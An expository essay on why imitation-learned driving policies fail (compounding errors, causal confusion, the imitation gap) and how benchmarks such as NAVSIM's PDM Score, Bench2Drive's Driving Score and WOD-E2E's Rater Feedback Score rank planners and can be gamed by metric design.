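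A further problem is that steering angles are continuous. A policy choosing between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one choosing an angle will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a policy then cannot achieve the kind of accuracy Foster and colleagues' proof requires. They also prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. This second result holds for any training method that uses only the expert's recordings, if the resulting policy is smooth and always gives the same action in the same state.

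The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not copy either expert. Any smooth policy that copies well therefore risks destabilising the system it is in. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy.

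Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem. One is action chunking, which means committing to a short sequence of actions before taking a new observation. Another is to use a diffusion policy, which generates an action from random noise in several steps and can give different actions in the same state. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the expert's data covers a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines action chunking and broader expert data as practical remedies.

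Simchowitz and colleagues' setting is closer to driving because steering and acceleration are continuous, but they deliberately chose difficult systems. Many driving planners already plan several seconds ahead, and logs from many drivers cover more situations than logs of one expert repeating a task. Neither proof therefore establishes how fast errors grow on a real road.

### Copying the wrong cue

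A policy can also predict the driver's actions well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the dashboard is in the camera's view, the policy can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This rule predicts most of the recorded braking, but it fails on the road because the light only comes on after the car has started braking. The policy would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information.

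The previous action, like the brake light, often predicts the current one, since a driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues tested this on Atari games by adding a symbol to the screen that showed the player's previous action. In Pong, the policy that could see the symbol predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better than the policy that couldn't, but it scored lower when it played.

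They also reproduced results from an earlier driving study set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared policies with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a lot between runs, but all three driving measures point the same way.

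Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that produces good driving. The search uses either test drives or questions to an expert, and it needed far fewer questions than DAgger. However, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the experiments used simplified environments to which the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. It proposes a method designed specifically to prevent copying of the previous action, and this method learns from recordings alone.

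A well-known driving example is the inertia problem, in which a car stops and won't start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on recordings of an automated driver in CARLA. The network received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. In nearly every frame of a car waiting at a red light, the car is stationary and the right action is to stay stationary. The network can therefore learn not to accelerate when the car's speed is zero, whatever the light shows.

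More data sometimes made this worse. In an empty town with unfamiliar streets and weather, the network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. The network trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Codevilla and colleagues also found that, with more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still and did not apply the throttle. But in the same town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13% to 8% with the larger dataset.

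They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use cues such as traffic lights and free space. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in unfamiliar weather from 66% to 90% in the empty town, but only from 54% to 56% with regular traffic. These are old results from a network that saw a single frame, so they are weak evidence about how current planners perform. However, the mechanism does not depend on the network's age, and Li and colleagues still list causal confusion among the reasons why errors build up.

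### When the driver saw more than the car

Sometimes the driver's action was right only because the driver knew something the car does not. This mismatch is called the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather and then has to drive in fog. It copies the speed of drivers who could see far ahead. It ought to slow down, but none of the drivers needed to, so the logs contain no examples of slowing down for fog.

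A small maze experiment shows the effect. The expert could see where the goal was and went straight to it. The learner could see only the squares around it, so it needed to search for the goal, but it never learned to search because the expert never did. When it copied an expert with the same limited view, it learned the task quickly.

For driving, Grislain and colleagues used Waymax, a simulator that replays real Waymo recordings, and restricted the car's view in five ways. They trained one policy on human driving alone and another with an added penalty of one point for every step in which the car overlapped another vehicle or left the road. Each policy drove about 44,000 recorded scenes, and the table gives the share of scenes in which it collided or left the road at least once.

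| What the car perceives | Collision, imitation only | Collision, with penalty | Off road, imitation only | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24% | 21.17% | 7.78% | 6.69% |
| Its own position with a typical error of 3 m | 22.26% | 20.94% | 8.73% | 7.25% |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.00% | 21.70% | 7.96% | 6.85% |
| Only what lies within 6 m | 23.47% | 22.73% | 5.73% | 4.49% |
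| Only what lies within 4 m | 24.30% | 24.25% | 7.18% | 4.28% |
| Only a 120-degree cone reaching 4 m | 25.16% | 24.65% | 8.34% | 7.00% |

The penalty helped with every view, although some of the differences are tiny. Grislain and colleagues noticed that the policy trained with the penalty braked hard when another vehicle came into view, whereas the human drivers had seen the vehicle earlier and slowed smoothly.

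The driving results are weaker evidence for the imitation gap than the maze results. Cutting the view to 4 metres raised the collision rate of pure imitation by only about two percentage points, and it slightly lowered the share of scenes in which the car left the road. The penalty also helped when the car could perceive everything in the recording. Grislain and colleagues reply that the full recording still differs from what a human perceives, since a driver can hear a horn, for example. But the policy trained with the penalty also practised driving in the simulator, where it could learn from its own mistakes, and some of the improvement may come from that practice.

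The gap can be even larger in CARLA, where the expert is usually a program that reads the exact position and speed of everything from the simulator. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that such a program is hard to copy because it brakes for pedestrians the cameras cannot see and uses the other cars' exact speeds to drive through narrow gaps in traffic. A policy that receives only camera images has no visible cause to link to the braking, and the examples make driving through narrow gaps appear safe in general.

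They rewrote the program to drive as if it had the policy's sensors. It now ignores road users outside the camera view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a lane. They then trained the same network twice, once on data from the old program and once on the same amount from the new one. They measured the results with Driving Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about 2 kilometres long, the score rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On Bench2Drive, where routes average 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two programs drive about equally well, so the improvement comes from the new one being easier to copy.

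The program also knew the whole route, while the policy received a single point to aim for, which led to another shortcut. If the point was in the next lane, the car sometimes steered sharply towards it and ignored the traffic. Changing how the network used the point and adding the previous and next points raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. But the car had also relied on the point to get back on course after drifting, and it left the route more often once the point had less influence on its steering.

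With more data, better sensors and a larger network, the policy scored 95 on Bench2Drive, close to the program's 97, and 62 on Longest6 v2, where the program scored 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and the policy's inability to recover after leaving the route. They tested only a rule-based program as the expert, so whether the method works with human drivers is unknown. It would be harder to apply to them, because engineers can hide a pedestrian from a program but cannot make a human driver ignore one.

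### Averaging two good manoeuvres

Navigation commands stop a policy from averaging left and right turns at a junction, but they don't settle many smaller choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass. Suppose a box is in the middle of a wide lane, and half of the recorded drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. Driving straight into the box gives an average squared error of 2.25, against 4.5 for always going left, so minimising squared error teaches the policy to hit the box. Using plain distance doesn't fix this, because every position between the two paths has the same average error, including the one that hits the box.

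A policy can avoid this by predicting several possible paths, each with a probability, and then choosing one. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) did this in *ChauffeurNet* with a network that maps how likely the car is to be at each nearby position. In one example, they hid the car's past motion, so the network had no information about the car's speed. The map for the next moment stretched along the road, covering a range of speeds. Once the system had picked a point, the maps for later moments narrowed to match the speed that point implied. Li and colleagues list several newer designs with the same aim, including diffusion models and planners that choose from a set of typical paths.

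These designs stop the policy from blending two good paths, but the policy still has to choose one that suits the current traffic. A path to the left of the box is no use if a car is coming the other way.

### Adding mistakes that nobody made

Bansal and colleagues at Waymo trained a policy by pure imitation on roughly 30 million examples from about 60 days of continuous driving, none of which included a real collision. The policy got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. More hours of similar driving do not necessarily help. In most of Codevilla and colleagues' tests, 10 hours of data gave better results than 100, and their policy reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones.

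ChauffeurNet added synthetic examples of the missing situations. Its network receives a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the route and boxes for other road users, and outputs a path. Because the input is a drawing, it is easy to move the car in a recorded example. Bansal and colleagues kept the start and end of the path, shifted the car by up to half a metre in each direction near the middle, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the new position to give the network an example of getting back on course, and discarded curves that were too sharp for a car to follow. Altered examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve.

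Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. Bansal and colleagues kept these paths and added terms to the loss that penalise overlap with obstacles or off-road areas. They also switched off the part of the loss that rewards copying for a random half of the examples, so the network had to learn from the penalties on those examples.

Simulation tests compared several versions of the driving policy, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the pure imitation policy never recovered. Adding altered examples let it recover in half of the cases, and the final version always recovered. When a parked car blocked part of the road, the final version hit it in 10% of cases, while the others hit it about half the time. In some of these cases the car was approaching too fast for any driver to get round. However, the final version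 twice clipped the edge of the road while trying to pass a slow car, and a version that simply gave less weight to copying did better in that situation.

ChauffeurNet had a similar brake-light problem. Because the network received the car's past motion as input, it could learn to stop at stop signs only when the car was already slowing down, and would then never stop when driving by itself. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples. They tested the final version with and without stop signs in the drawing, and it behaved correctly in all the test scenes. The policy later drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights.

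However, altering recorded examples only prepares the car for mistakes the designers thought to add. A car trained on examples shifted by half a metre learns to return to its lane, but not what to do after entering a junction at the wrong moment. The other road users in an altered example still move as they did in the recording, so the car cannot learn how they would respond to it. Bansal and colleagues expected that merging and other close interactions would need trial and error in simulation. Altering examples is also much harder for a policy that uses camera images, because it requires an image from a position the car never occupied. Codevilla and colleagues instead disturbed the car while the expert was driving in the CARLA simulator. They briefly pushed the steering off course and trained only on the expert's corrections, but doing the same in real traffic would be dangerous.

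The penalties for collisions and leaving the road bring back some of the work that imitation was supposed to avoid, since a designer has to choose and weight them. They also made the policy look worse on the simplest test, which is predicting the human driver's path in ordinary recorded scenes. Pure imitation did this more accurately than the final version of ChauffeurNet, although it drove much worse.

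## How do benchmarks score a driving model?

The test that favoured ChauffeurNet's pure imitation policy measured displacement error, which is still widely used. Among newer benchmarks, NAVSIM uses the PDM Score, Bench2Drive uses the Driving Score, and Waymo's WOD-E2E uses the Rater Feedback Score, which measures how close a plan comes to paths that human raters have graded. Each of these metrics ranks some drives above others, as a reward does, so each contains a judgement about what good driving is.

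### Displacement error

Let $p_t$ be the car's planned position at step $t$, $h_t$ the human driver's position at the same moment, and $T$ the number of steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - h_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert p_T - h_T\rVert$$

Both are in metres, and lower is better.

Suppose a driver going at 10 m/s overtakes a cyclist, leaving 1.5 metres of space, and draws level after four seconds. One planner brakes gently, losing 1 m/s every second, and stays behind the cyclist. Measured against the driver's position every half second, its average error is 3.2 metres and its final error is 8 metres. Another planner matches the driver's speed but drifts steadily to the right until it is 1.6 metres off the driver's line, where it hits the cyclist. Its average error is 0.9 metres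 and its final error is 1.6 metres, so it scores far better.

A driver who overtakes a cyclist could also have stayed behind, but the log only contains what the driver did. Displacement error, which measures distance from the logged path, therefore penalizes a safe path that differs from it. The *NAVSIM* paper gives this as a central reason for replacing the metric. In one test scene from *FPD-Drive* (2026), a planner covered 37 metres in four seconds where the human driver had covered 25. That could put its final error at around 12 metres, yet the plan passed all of NAVSIM's safety checks.

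Papers calculate even this simple measure in different ways. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) lists differences between papers that report nuScenes results under the same metric names, including how they average over time and which frames they leave out. For example, averaging only the errors at whole seconds would raise the braking planner's figure from 3.2 to 3.75 metres.

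Displacement error has the practical advantage of needing only the recorded path. The other scores need a map and labelled road users, a simulator, or human raters.

### The PDM Score

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a planner that follows hand-written rules and won the 2023 nuPlan competition. It generates a number of possible paths, simulates each one, scores them, and drives the best. NAVSIM's designers borrowed the scoring formula, so their benchmark measures other planners by one planner's definition of good driving:

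$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

A simulated controller first tries to follow the plan with realistic steering and acceleration. The benchmark then checks the resulting motion, so a plan can't score well by relying on movements that no car could make.

| Part | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | Whether the car causes a collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for hitting a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1 |
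| DAC (drivable area compliance) | Whether every corner of the car stays on a lane, junction or parking area | 0 or 1 |
| TTC (time to collision) | Whether the car would hit something within 0.9 seconds if it held its speed and direction | 0 if this happens at any step, otherwise 1 |
| EP (ego progress) | Distance along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could cover safely | 0 to 1 |
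| C (comfort) | Whether acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits | 0 or 1 |

A smooth plan that stays safe and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same plan passes too close to another car, the time-to-collision (TTC) term drops to 0 and the score falls to 0.5. If one corner of the car leaves the road, the score is 0 regardless of the rest of the plan. The published result is the average over all test scenes, usually multiplied by 100.

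Replayed traffic cannot avoid the car, so scoring requires a rule for which collisions are the car's fault. Dauner and colleagues explain that the car is at fault if it hits something stationary, if its front hits anything, or if its side hits something while the car is in a junction or straddling lanes. Some other collisions are ignored, such as those while the car is standing still. Some collisions from behind are also ignored, which gives little incentive to design a planner that watches the traffic behind it.

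NAVSIM scores progress as a percentage of the distance that the rule-based planner covers when it knows the exact positions of all road users. It uses a relative measure because 20 metres in four seconds is slow on an open road but fast in a queue. The recorded human drivers average 87.5% on progress. They get full marks for avoiding collisions and near misses and for staying on the road, so progress accounts for almost all of the gap between their overall score of 94.8 and the maximum of 100.

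The planner that sets the benchmark's standard for distance travelled scores only 89.1 itself, according to *Driving on Registers* (2026). It travels farther than the human drivers but has more collisions and near misses. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the planner's distance does not raise the standard if the planner leaves the road or hits another road user. The standard still requires cars to go faster than careful human drivers did in the same scenes.

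The progress ratio means little when even the rule-based planner can't cover 5 metres, for example in a traffic jam. In these cases NAVSIM discards low progress scores, and *FlowR2A* specifies that EP defaults to 1.

The comfort term has almost no effect. Nearly every planner scores between 99.9 and 100 on it, including a baseline that drives straight at a constant speed. *FlowR2A* attributes this to a known fault in the calculation, which marks almost every path as comfortable. So in practice, any plan that passes the collision and road checks starts with 2 of the 12 points.

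The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from the rule-based planner and the 2023 nuPlan competition. In NAVSIM's own analysis, equal weights would have left the top three entries in its first competition in the same order. This suggests that the exact weights matter little for ranking good planners, but it doesn't show that near misses and lost progress are equally bad.

### What the extended PDM Score adds

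The original score has no term for traffic lights, stop signs or fuel. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, fill some of these gaps in NAVSIM's second version, which uses an extended formula:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

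Two of the new terms multiply the whole score. Driving direction compliance (DDC) is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres against the traffic within a second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. Traffic light compliance (TLC) is 0 if the car runs a red light.

The other new terms join the weighted average. Lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for too long, not counting junctions. History comfort (HC) replaces the faulty comfort term. It checks the plan together with the recorded motion just before it, so a plan that begins with a sudden jolt now scores lower. Extended comfort (EC) compares plans made half a second apart and penalises a planner whose plans keep changing.

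The extended score also has a human filter, which runs the human driver's path through the same checks and gives the model full marks on any check the human failed. For example, if the driver crossed into the oncoming lane to get around a parked lorry, a model that does the same loses no points for it. *MORE* (2026) describes the same rule.

The filter also keeps false traffic-light labels from lowering a model's score. Dauner and colleagues had left traffic lights out of the original score because software fills in some of nuPlan's labels for them, and the human drivers often appeared to run red lights when they had not.

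But the filter can't distinguish careless driving from a wrong label or a sensible exception. If the driver ran a red light, the model can run it too without penalty. Because the filter depends only on whether the human failed a check, the model's violation doesn't have to resemble the human's. If the driver moved half a metre left to avoid a pothole, the model could drift right for no reason without penalty.

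Extended scores from different papers are not always comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers later corrected how the filter worked. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction under separate names. The hardest test set has two stages, one with recorded scenes and one with synthetic continuations of them, and the scorer multiplies the two averages. A planner that averages 0.8 on the first stage and 0.7 on the second scores 0.56. This is one reason the larger version of FPD-Drive scores 95.5 on NAVSIM's original test and 58.1 on the hardest one.

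The formula is also spreading beyond research benchmarks. Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documents a version for Autoware, an open-source software system for self-driving cars.

### The Driving Score

Bench2Drive uses the Driving Score from earlier CARLA benchmarks. For $n$ routes, the formula is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

$R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed, and $p_{ij}$ is the penalty factor for its $j$-th infraction there. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists the factors:

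| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting something else | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Failing to give way | 0.70 |
| Taking more than four minutes over a scenario | 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.70 |

A car that finishes its route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42. Distance driven off the road does not count as completed. No penalty factor applies when a car strays more than 30 metres from the route, stands still for three minutes or exceeds the total time limit, but it loses points for the part of the route it fails to complete.

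The main penalty factors have not changed for years. *TransFuser* (2022) gives the same values in an earlier CARLA benchmark for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects and for running red lights, and describes them only as "pre-defined".

Researchers disagree about how to treat slow driving. Early CARLA benchmarks had no penalty for it, and *SimLingo* (2025) notes that most models drove very slowly as a result, because slow driving makes it much easier to react to other road users. CARLA later introduced the factor of 0.7. Bench2Drive's own rules leave it out of the Driving Score and report a separate Efficiency figure. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this figure compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 evenly spaced points along the route. (Bench2Drive reports comfort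 separately as well, with a measure that has faults of its own.)

The choice of rules considerably affects a model's score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* that the model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. Bench2Drive's rules also allow more time for each route.

Route length matters even more, because the factors multiply. If a car runs one red light every 500 metres, it commits four infractions on a 2-kilometre route and scores 100 × 0.7⁴, or 24. The same driving averages 91 on 150-metre routes, because only about three in ten include an infraction. *BLUE* (2026) makes the same point about Longest6 v2, so the formula may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues' best policy scored so much lower there than on Bench2Drive.

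On long routes, a car can also score higher by stopping early. If it has driven 70% of the route without a fault but is bound to hit another vehicle before the end, it scores 70 by stopping now and 60 by finishing. *SimLingo* describes this problem and says that it does not arise on Bench2Drive, where the routes are short.

Bench2Drive also publishes a much stricter measure, the Success Rate, which is the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a model with a Driving Score of 86.97 and a Success Rate of 71.97%. Despite its high Driving Score, the model failed on more than a quarter of the 220 routes, each of which contains just one dangerous situation.

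### The Rater Feedback Score

Xu and colleagues used human raters for WOD-E2E partly because the PDM Score cannot handle hazards that are hard to track. The PDM Score also gives zero to any plan that leaves the road, although putting two wheels on the verge may be the best response in an emergency.

The labelling has three steps:

1. A rater watches the recording and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is clearly visible and the recorded car has begun to respond.
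2. A trained model proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed and direction and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three, at least one of which has to be good driving.
3. The rater grades each of the three, starting from 10 points. A safety problem, a broken law or a late reaction costs 2 points each. Unnecessary braking or inefficient driving costs 1 point each. If a path has several faults at once, the rater may deduct more.

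Raters can see what other road users did next, so they can check whether a path would have led to a collision. But this hindsight may make a path past a parked van look safer than it was if nobody happened to step out.

A new plan then gets marks for being close to one of the graded paths. The scorer compares positions at 3 and 5 seconds and allows some distance around each path, called the trust region. For a car that starts at 11 m/s or more, this is 4 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre to either side at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. These distances shrink with speed and are half as large below 1.4 m/s. The score from a path with grade $s$ is

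$$s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}, \qquad d=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ are the gaps along and across the path, and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ are the allowed distances. Inside the trust region, the plan gets the full grade. Outside it, the score falls tenfold for each further multiple of the allowed distance.

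At each of the two times, the scorer takes the best result from the three paths. It averages these two numbers and raises anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose the nearest path has a grade of 8, and the plan misses it by 1.5 times the allowed distance at 3 seconds but is within the trust region at 5 seconds. The score is 8 × 0.1^0.5, or 2.5, at 3 seconds and 8 at 5 seconds, for an average of about 5.3. For a fast car, being another half metre to the side can lower the result from 8 to 5.3.

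Any plan that is far from all three paths gets the floor score of 4. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model that turned right where every graded path turned left. A good plan that resembles none of the three paths would also get 4, although the raters' choice of varied paths should make this less common. Because of the floor, results lie between 4 and 10, and the submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail all score between 7.5 and 8.0.

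To validate the score, Xu and colleagues made a series of changes that they expected to improve a model, such as training it on rare situations and adding cameras. The score rose at each step, from 7.14 to 7.39. This is fairly weak evidence because it only shows that the score agrees with its designers' expectations, and none of the models was tested in closed-loop driving.

They also compared the Rater Feedback Score with average displacement error across 19 submissions and found only mild agreement. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors but a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had one of the best rater scores but a higher displacement error than many others. At least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to driving in rare situations. The cyclist example suggests that it is more likely to be displacement error, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

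### A crash and a parked car under each score

The table uses the four scores to compare a car that crashes and a car that stays parked, a comparison taken from Knox and colleagues. The figures come from applying the published formulas to invented drives and do not appear in the benchmark papers.

| Score | Perfect result | Crash | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error | 0 m | 0.9 m (drifting into the cyclist) | 22.5 m |
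| Driving Score | 100 | 30 (hitting another car halfway and stopping) | 0 |
| PDM Score | 1 | 0 | 0.58, or 1 where little progress is possible |
| Rater Feedback Score | 10 | 4 if far from every graded path | 4 if far from every graded path |

Displacement error and the Driving Score both rank the car that crashes above the one that stays still. The Driving Score also gives a car that hits a pedestrian and completes the route 50, the same as one that drives the first half faultlessly and then gets stuck. A car that runs two red lights without hitting anyone scores 49, just below the one that hit the pedestrian.

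All the models compared in a benchmark are meant to finish the route, but some get stuck, and the formula determines how they rank against models that keep going and hit things. A model that always stops safely at 45% of the route gets a lower Driving Score than one that always finishes after hitting a pedestrian. Both have a Success Rate of zero, which seems closer to how most people would judge them.

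The PDM Score passes the test. A stationary car that stays put gets no points for progress but full marks for comfort and for avoiding near misses, which gives 7/12, or 0.58. (A moving car that stops abruptly may lose the comfort points too.) If the rule-based planner could not have covered 5 metres, the stationary car gets full marks, as it should in a traffic jam. In other scenes, staying put scores the same as making full progress with a near miss, because progress and avoiding near misses have equal weight.

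The break-even calculation for rewards gives a less reassuring result when applied to benchmark scores. A perfect plan scores 1, a plan that causes a serious at-fault crash scores 0, and a plan to stay still scores 0.58. A planner that produces seven perfect plans for every five crashes therefore scores about the same as a stationary car. Each plan lasts four seconds, so that planner would crash about every ten seconds. The test scenes are harder than ordinary driving, but no passenger would accept that crash rate in any conditions.

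A PDM Score cannot go below zero, so even the worst crash in NAVSIM can lose only the points for one scene. A reward can instead subtract as many points for a collision as its designer chooses. NAVSIM has no penalty for slow driving, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one. On its own, this penalty would lower the score for staying still and make risky driving look better by comparison.

The limit on how much a crash can lower a planner's score also affects comparisons between good planners. If a planner with the human drivers' average score of 94.8 started crashing in 1% of scenes, it could make up the loss by increasing its progress in the other scenes by 2.3 percentage points. Something like this may explain how recent models have outscored the human drivers. The standard version of FPD-Drive scores 94.9, just above the human drivers, and makes more progress (91.3% against 87.5%). But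 it gets a zero for a collision or for leaving the road in 1.35% of scenes, or roughly 160 of the 12,000, while the human drivers have no such failures.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. NAVSIM's designers removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, so the human results partly reflect that selection. Before filtering, human drivers averaged 97.0 for staying on the road and 99.4 for avoiding collisions in the data used to select the training scenes. Dauner and colleagues say that many of the apparent human failures came from misplaced boxes around objects or a car outline that was too large. Some of FPD-Drive's failures may have the same causes.

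The Rater Feedback Score gives a floor score of 4 to any plan far from all the graded paths, so it cannot separate two such plans. When a plan matches a graded path, its score depends on the raters' deductions. Under the basic rules, a path whose only fault is a safety problem gets 8 points, the same as one with unnecessary braking and inefficient driving. A real collision would probably also involve a late reaction or a broken law, which would lower the grade to 6 or 4 before any extra deduction. But for the safety problem itself, the basic rules deduct 2 points whether the path passes a little too close to a cyclist or runs the cyclist over, and leave any further deduction to the raters' discretion.

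The lane-keeping term in the extended PDM Score rewards a habit, since a car half a metre from the centre of its lane has not harmed anyone. It is less dangerous than similar terms in the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined, because it can lower the score by at most an eighth, whereas hitting a pedestrian reduces the score to zero. The score also counts some mistakes twice, because a car about to cause a collision will usually fail the near-miss check first.

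NAVSIM's designers call their formula a starting point and expect that future versions may need to judge several goals separately. Wang and colleagues recommend that leaderboards prominently display the parts of the PDM Score alongside the total. The totals for FPD-Drive and the human drivers differ by 0.1, but the parts show that one made more progress and the other had fewer failures.

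## What do scores on recorded scenes show?

Some planners now outscore human drivers on NAVSIM, but they may not drive better. A planner might earn a high score without using information that safe driving requires, such as where the other cars are. Its score might also poorly predict how it drives when its actions affect what happens next. Researchers have tested for both problems.

### Planning without cameras

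In 2023, Jiang-Tian Zhai and colleagues published AD-MLP, a small neural network that planned paths on nuScenes without any images. Its inputs were the navigation command, the car's recent path, and measurements of the car's motion such as speed. It scored competitively with planners that used cameras. Ego-MLP, from a group led by Zhiqi Li, left out the recent path and still scored well. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) review these results in *Driving on Memory* and attribute them mainly to the many easy scenes in nuScenes. A car doing 10 m/s on an open road will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds, and a network can learn this without images of the road. Li's group also checked whether the plans stayed on the road and found failures that displacement error had not revealed.

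The larger nuPlan dataset had a similar weakness. A planner called PDM-Open got a high open-loop score there by following the centre line of a suitable lane and largely ignoring other road users.

In response, NAVSIM removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, and replaced displacement error with the PDM Score. Holding speed and direction now scores 20.7 out of 100, and a small network given only the car's motion and navigation command scores 66.4. The best camera planners score over 93. Bench2Drive is even harder for planners without cameras. One of them, AD-MLP, completed none of the benchmark's 220 routes without an infraction. Planners now seemed to need information about their surroundings to score well.

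### Driving from memory

Cameras record things that stay in place, such as lanes and crossings, and things that change, such as traffic and signals. Löwens and colleagues tested how much of a NAVSIM score depends on the things that change. They replaced the test-scene images given to DrivoR, a camera planner, with memories of other drives through the same place.

DrivoR, introduced in *Driving on Registers*, uses three networks. The first condenses the images from four cameras into 64 vectors (lists of numbers). The second proposes 64 paths, and the third predicts how well each path would do on each part of the PDM Score. DrivoR then picks the path with the best predicted total.

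The memory version works as follows:

1. The image network processes the training drives and stores its vectors for each moment, along with the car's position and heading.
2. In a test scene, the planner retrieves up to ten stored moments from within 20 metres, each from a different drive.
3. A small added network shortens each memory to eight vectors, taking into account where the earlier car was relative to the current one.
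4. The planner uses these vectors in place of the current images. It still receives the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command.

Most of the memories come from several weeks before or after the test scene, so they contain nothing about the current traffic. The table shows the results on NAVSIM's original test, including a version of DrivoR that used a detailed map instead of memories. "Motion" means the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command.

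| Planner's inputs | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | No near miss | Progress | PDM Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Motion and cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Motion and memories | 98.3 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| Motion and map | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
| Motion only | 96.1 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 62.8 | 72.9 |

The memory planner scored 91.1 without seeing any of the traffic in the test scenes, only 2.6 points below the camera version. It beat several well-known camera planners, including ReCogDrive (90.8), AutoVLA (89.1) and UniAD (83.4). With a single memory per scene, it still scored 89.8. The map helped less, perhaps because memories also contain hints about how busy a place usually is.

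The progress term fell the most, by 4 points, because the memory planner drove more cautiously where traffic was likely to be dense. The collision term fell by only 0.7 points, but this meant that the points lost to collisions rose from 1.0 to 1.7 per hundred, an increase of 70%.

A planner can avoid cars it can't see partly because the human driver could see them. Suppose the recording starts just after the driver has begun to brake for a cyclist at a junction. The planner receives the car's deceleration as an input, and its memories show a junction ahead, so it continues braking. The plan passes the collision check although the planner had no input showing the cyclist. Löwens and colleagues found that this explained most of the scenes they examined in which the memory planner stopped at a crossing or a red light. The test also lasts only four seconds, so a cautious car has little time to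 hit anything.

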